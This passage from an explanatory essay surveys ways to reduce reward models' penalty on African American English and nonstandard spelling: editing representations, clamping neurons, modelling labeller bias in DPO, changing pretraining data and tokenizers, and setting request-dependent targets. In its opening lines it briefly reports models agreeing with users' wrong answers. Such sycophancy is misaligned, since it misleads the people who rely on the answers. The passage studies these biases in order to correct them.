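The method worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, the position of an answer in a list. On new math problems with 64 answers each, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of problems where the top-scoring answer was correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

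Fein and colleagues did not test dialect or spelling, but it is possible to work out part of the result. Let d be the average difference between the representations of standard and dialect answers, and w the weights of the scalar head. The average reward gap is w · d. If p points along d, removing it leaves

w · (d − (p · d) p) = w · (d − d) = 0

So the average gap on the pairs used to find the direction disappears by construction, but individual answers could still have large gaps in opposite directions that average to zero. A developer would need to check the gap on other AAE text, and whether the edited model still judges quality well.

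In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida intervene earlier in the network. They measure five features of each response: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature and hold them at their median values from 500 examples. They chose how many neurons to hold by searching over settings, and the result was less than 2% of the total.

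The gains in ranking accuracy were small. For FsfairX, one of the reward models with an AAE penalty, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.68% to 86.80%. It rose from 71.1% to 72.2% on pairs where the better response has fewer exclamation marks, but fell from 75.6% to 74.9% on pairs where the better response has fewer paragraphs. The effect on chatbots was larger. For a Llama 3 chatbot trained on data selected with a smaller reward model, the intervention raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.5% to 41.9%.

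The five features don't include dialect or spelling. A developer could add a count of nonstandard spellings, but the neurons that respond to these spellings may also help the model recognize correctly spelled words, as Tsuji and colleagues found in language models.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports the only test of this type of intervention on AAE, using language models. It finds the average difference between representations of AAE and standard text, then adds this direction in the four layers that most affect the choice of dialect. Without the intervention, the six models chose an AAE continuation over a standard one in 30% to 44% of cases after an AAE context. With the added direction, they did so in 50% to 66%, compared with 42% to 54% after fine-tuning on dialect text. Their choices after standard English changed by less than three points.

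This method would need changing for a reward model. Adding the same vector to every answer's final representation changes every score by the same amount, so the reward gap stays the same. A developer would have to add the vector in earlier layers, so that later layers can make its effect differ between answers, or remove the direction as Fein and colleagues do.

### Correcting the labels

If the penalty comes from labellers, a developer can model their bias during training. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a number θₖ for each labeller k to the preference formula:

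P(k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ [δ(A) − δ(B)])

Here δ is 1 if a response has an attribute, such as standard spelling, and 0 if not. Training estimates θₖ along with the rewards. When a labeller with a positive θₖ chooses the standard answer, bias accounts for part of that choice in the formula, so the model learns less about quality from the example.

To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to AI answers and simulated labellers who favoured women's names. A small language model initially signed with a woman's name half the time. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) raised that probability to 0.96, while adding a bias term kept it to 0.55. With 227 real labellers who favoured long answers, the method removed about half of the extra length that DPO produced. The researchers suggest testing language variety next and note that the same term could be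 used to train separate reward models.

They prove that the method can use votes to measure how labellers' biases differ, but not the level of bias the labellers share. Suppose one labeller chooses standard answers 75% of the time and another 30%, which correspond to gaps of 1.10 and −0.85. The first then leans 1.95 further toward standard writing. But the votes fit equally well if standard writing deserves an extra 1.10 and only the second labeller is biased, or if it deserves nothing extra and both are. Someone therefore has to decide how much extra standard writing deserves, because the votes can't settle it.

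By default, Ferrara and colleagues let the trained model keep the reference model's rate of the attribute. A chatbot that wrote standard answers 20 times as often as respelled ones before preference training would still do so afterward. The default therefore removes the bias added by the preference labels but keeps the bias from pretraining.

Recruiting different labellers changes the average preference directly. In the earlier example, where two kinds of labeller supplied 90% and 10% of the labels, equal shares would cut the learned gap from 0.87 to 0.10. Researchers don't seem to have measured how such recruitment affects a reward model. It might not shrink the gap, since AAE speakers in one study rated a standard English chatbot higher than AAE ones. The new labellers also need dialect answers to compare, and existing datasets contain very few. If the labels come from a language model,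 replacing them with human labels may matter more, since GPT-4 was much harsher on errors than crowd workers were in Wu and Aji's experiment.

### Changing the pretraining text and the tokenizer

If the base model has seen too little nonstandard writing, developers can filter less of it out. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a reproduction of RefinedWeb, a well-known set of filters, keeps only 13% of the original web text, so there is plenty to restore. Its experiments with looser filtering suggest that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German, several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection produced better models than one pass over a larger, less filtered one. A company with a limited amount of text may therefore end up with a worse model if it loosens every filter.

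Deliberately adding nonstandard writing to the training data avoids much of this conflict. *BERnaT* (2025) trained Basque language models on a mixture that included social media, dialect and historical text. The models did better on tasks with nonstandard Basque and no worse on standard ones. The tasks tested language understanding, so the effect on rewards is unknown.

How much extra training text helps depends on what is nonstandard about the writing. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) altered Wikipedia text in nine ways and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on different amounts of it. They then tested the model on filling in missing words in text altered the same way. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on ordinary text after the same amount of training.

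| Alteration | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consonants swapped ("boots" to "poodz") | 4% | 7% | 32% | 39% |
| Grammatical endings dropped ("boots" to "boot") | 3% | 62% | 59% | 79% |
| Same spelling, split into single letters | 9% | 23% | 33% | 55% |
| Words replaced by narrower ones ("boot" to "buskin") | 0% | 4% | 20% | 62% |

The model adapted to missing endings after a few hundred sentences. It needed far more text for new words, but then improved sharply. With changed consonants, the last tenfold increase in text added only seven or eight points. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that more data won't solve changed spellings, because the model can't easily access the letters inside its tokens.

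That may be too pessimistic for AAE. Their respelling changes consonants throughout the text, whereas AAE writers respell some words in familiar ways, and pretraining uses far more text than their study did. Still, their results suggest that extra text should help more with dialect grammar and vocabulary than with phonetic respelling.

The evidence suggests that changing the tokenizer would not help much with respelling. Byte-level models handle some misspellings better but are hardly better with dialect, and the Twitter-based tokenizer that Wegmann and colleagues built brought almost no benefit. Changing the tokenizer also takes a lot of compute, because the base model needs further pretraining to learn the new tokens before it can be turned into a reward model again.

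### When the remedy doesn't match the cause

New labels may not remove a penalty that the reward model inherited from its base model. Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma reward models inherited different values, and that this difference largely disappeared only after training on about 100,000 preference pairs. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference. Using a larger base model may not help either, since the difference between the two families' language model probabilities generally grew with model size.

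Nonstandard writing is so rare in preference data that relabelling the existing pairs would give the reward model very little evidence against an inherited penalty. A developer would do better to add pairs that differ only in spelling or dialect.

A new tokenizer, conversely, would not remove a penalty that the model learned from labels or from the contexts in which a form appears. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the strongest trigger for the preference for standard English was negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Both words are common, and giving each its own token would not change what the model has learned about people who combine them.

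Correcting only the reward model also leaves the chatbot's own preference for common spellings in place, and removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) added a length penalty while training a language model. Its answers became shorter as intended, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth proves that a successful correction and a harmful substitution of one bias for another can give identical results in every test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses. A reward model that no longer penalizes "buildin'" could still favour formal vocabulary or long sentences, which may also disadvantage AAE. To find out whether a correction worked, a developer has to train a chatbot with the corrected reward and examine what it writes.

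### When should spelling count?

A reward model that ignored spelling completely would be useless for some requests, such as proofreading. If a user asked a chatbot to proofread a cover letter, the model would give the same score to a reply that corrected "recieve" and one that left it, so training would no longer favour the correction.

Strong consistency training can also erase users' real preferences. Suppose people choose the standard version of an answer 60% of the time, and a developer adds the squared reward gap, multiplied by α, to the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 without the added term, 0.22 when α is 0.1, and 0.04 when α is 1. Removing a direction from the representation is just as indiscriminate, because it applies whatever the prompt is.

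A better target is the gap that suits the request. For a prompt x, let p(x) be the share of relevant users who would choose the standard reply. The consistency term could then become

α [r(x, standard) − r(x, nonstandard) − g(x)]², where g(x) = ln[p(x) / (1 − p(x))]

With p(x) at 50%, the target g(x) is zero and the term is the same as before. The shares below are invented.

| Request | Users choosing the standard reply | Target gap |
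|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in my cover letter | 98% | 3.9 |
| Explain how a mortgage works | 60% | 0.4 |
| Write a text to my cousin in AAE | 10% | −2.2 |

There is good evidence that preferences vary with the situation. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how a language model should write in seven situations. Most answers favoured either standard English or an option to switch. Participants preferred standard English for email, but more of them accepted a model that automatically adapted to the user's dialect in text messages. Yet the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested penalized AAE replies almost equally whether the prompt was in standard English or AAE.

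The survey is also evidence against always replying in the user's dialect. Someone who asks about mortgages in AAE hasn't asked for an answer in AAE and may find one presumptuous. Letting users choose the reply dialect in a setting would give the reward model clearer information than a guess from their spelling. In either case, the user's dialect shouldn't change which of two explanations the reward model scores as more accurate.

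Scoring by request requires the reward model to recognize what the user wants, and developers have to collect preferences for many kinds of request from people who speak the dialect. Rewarding dialect when users ask for it could also reward caricature. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' AAE often contained stereotypes, expressed in an unusually positive tone. But when Sandoval and colleagues gave three language models a few real examples of AAE to follow, Black American readers judged the results as authentic as transcripts of real speech and did not find them mocking. Developers could start from such examples when building training pairs for dialect requests, and have AAE speakers choose between the replies.
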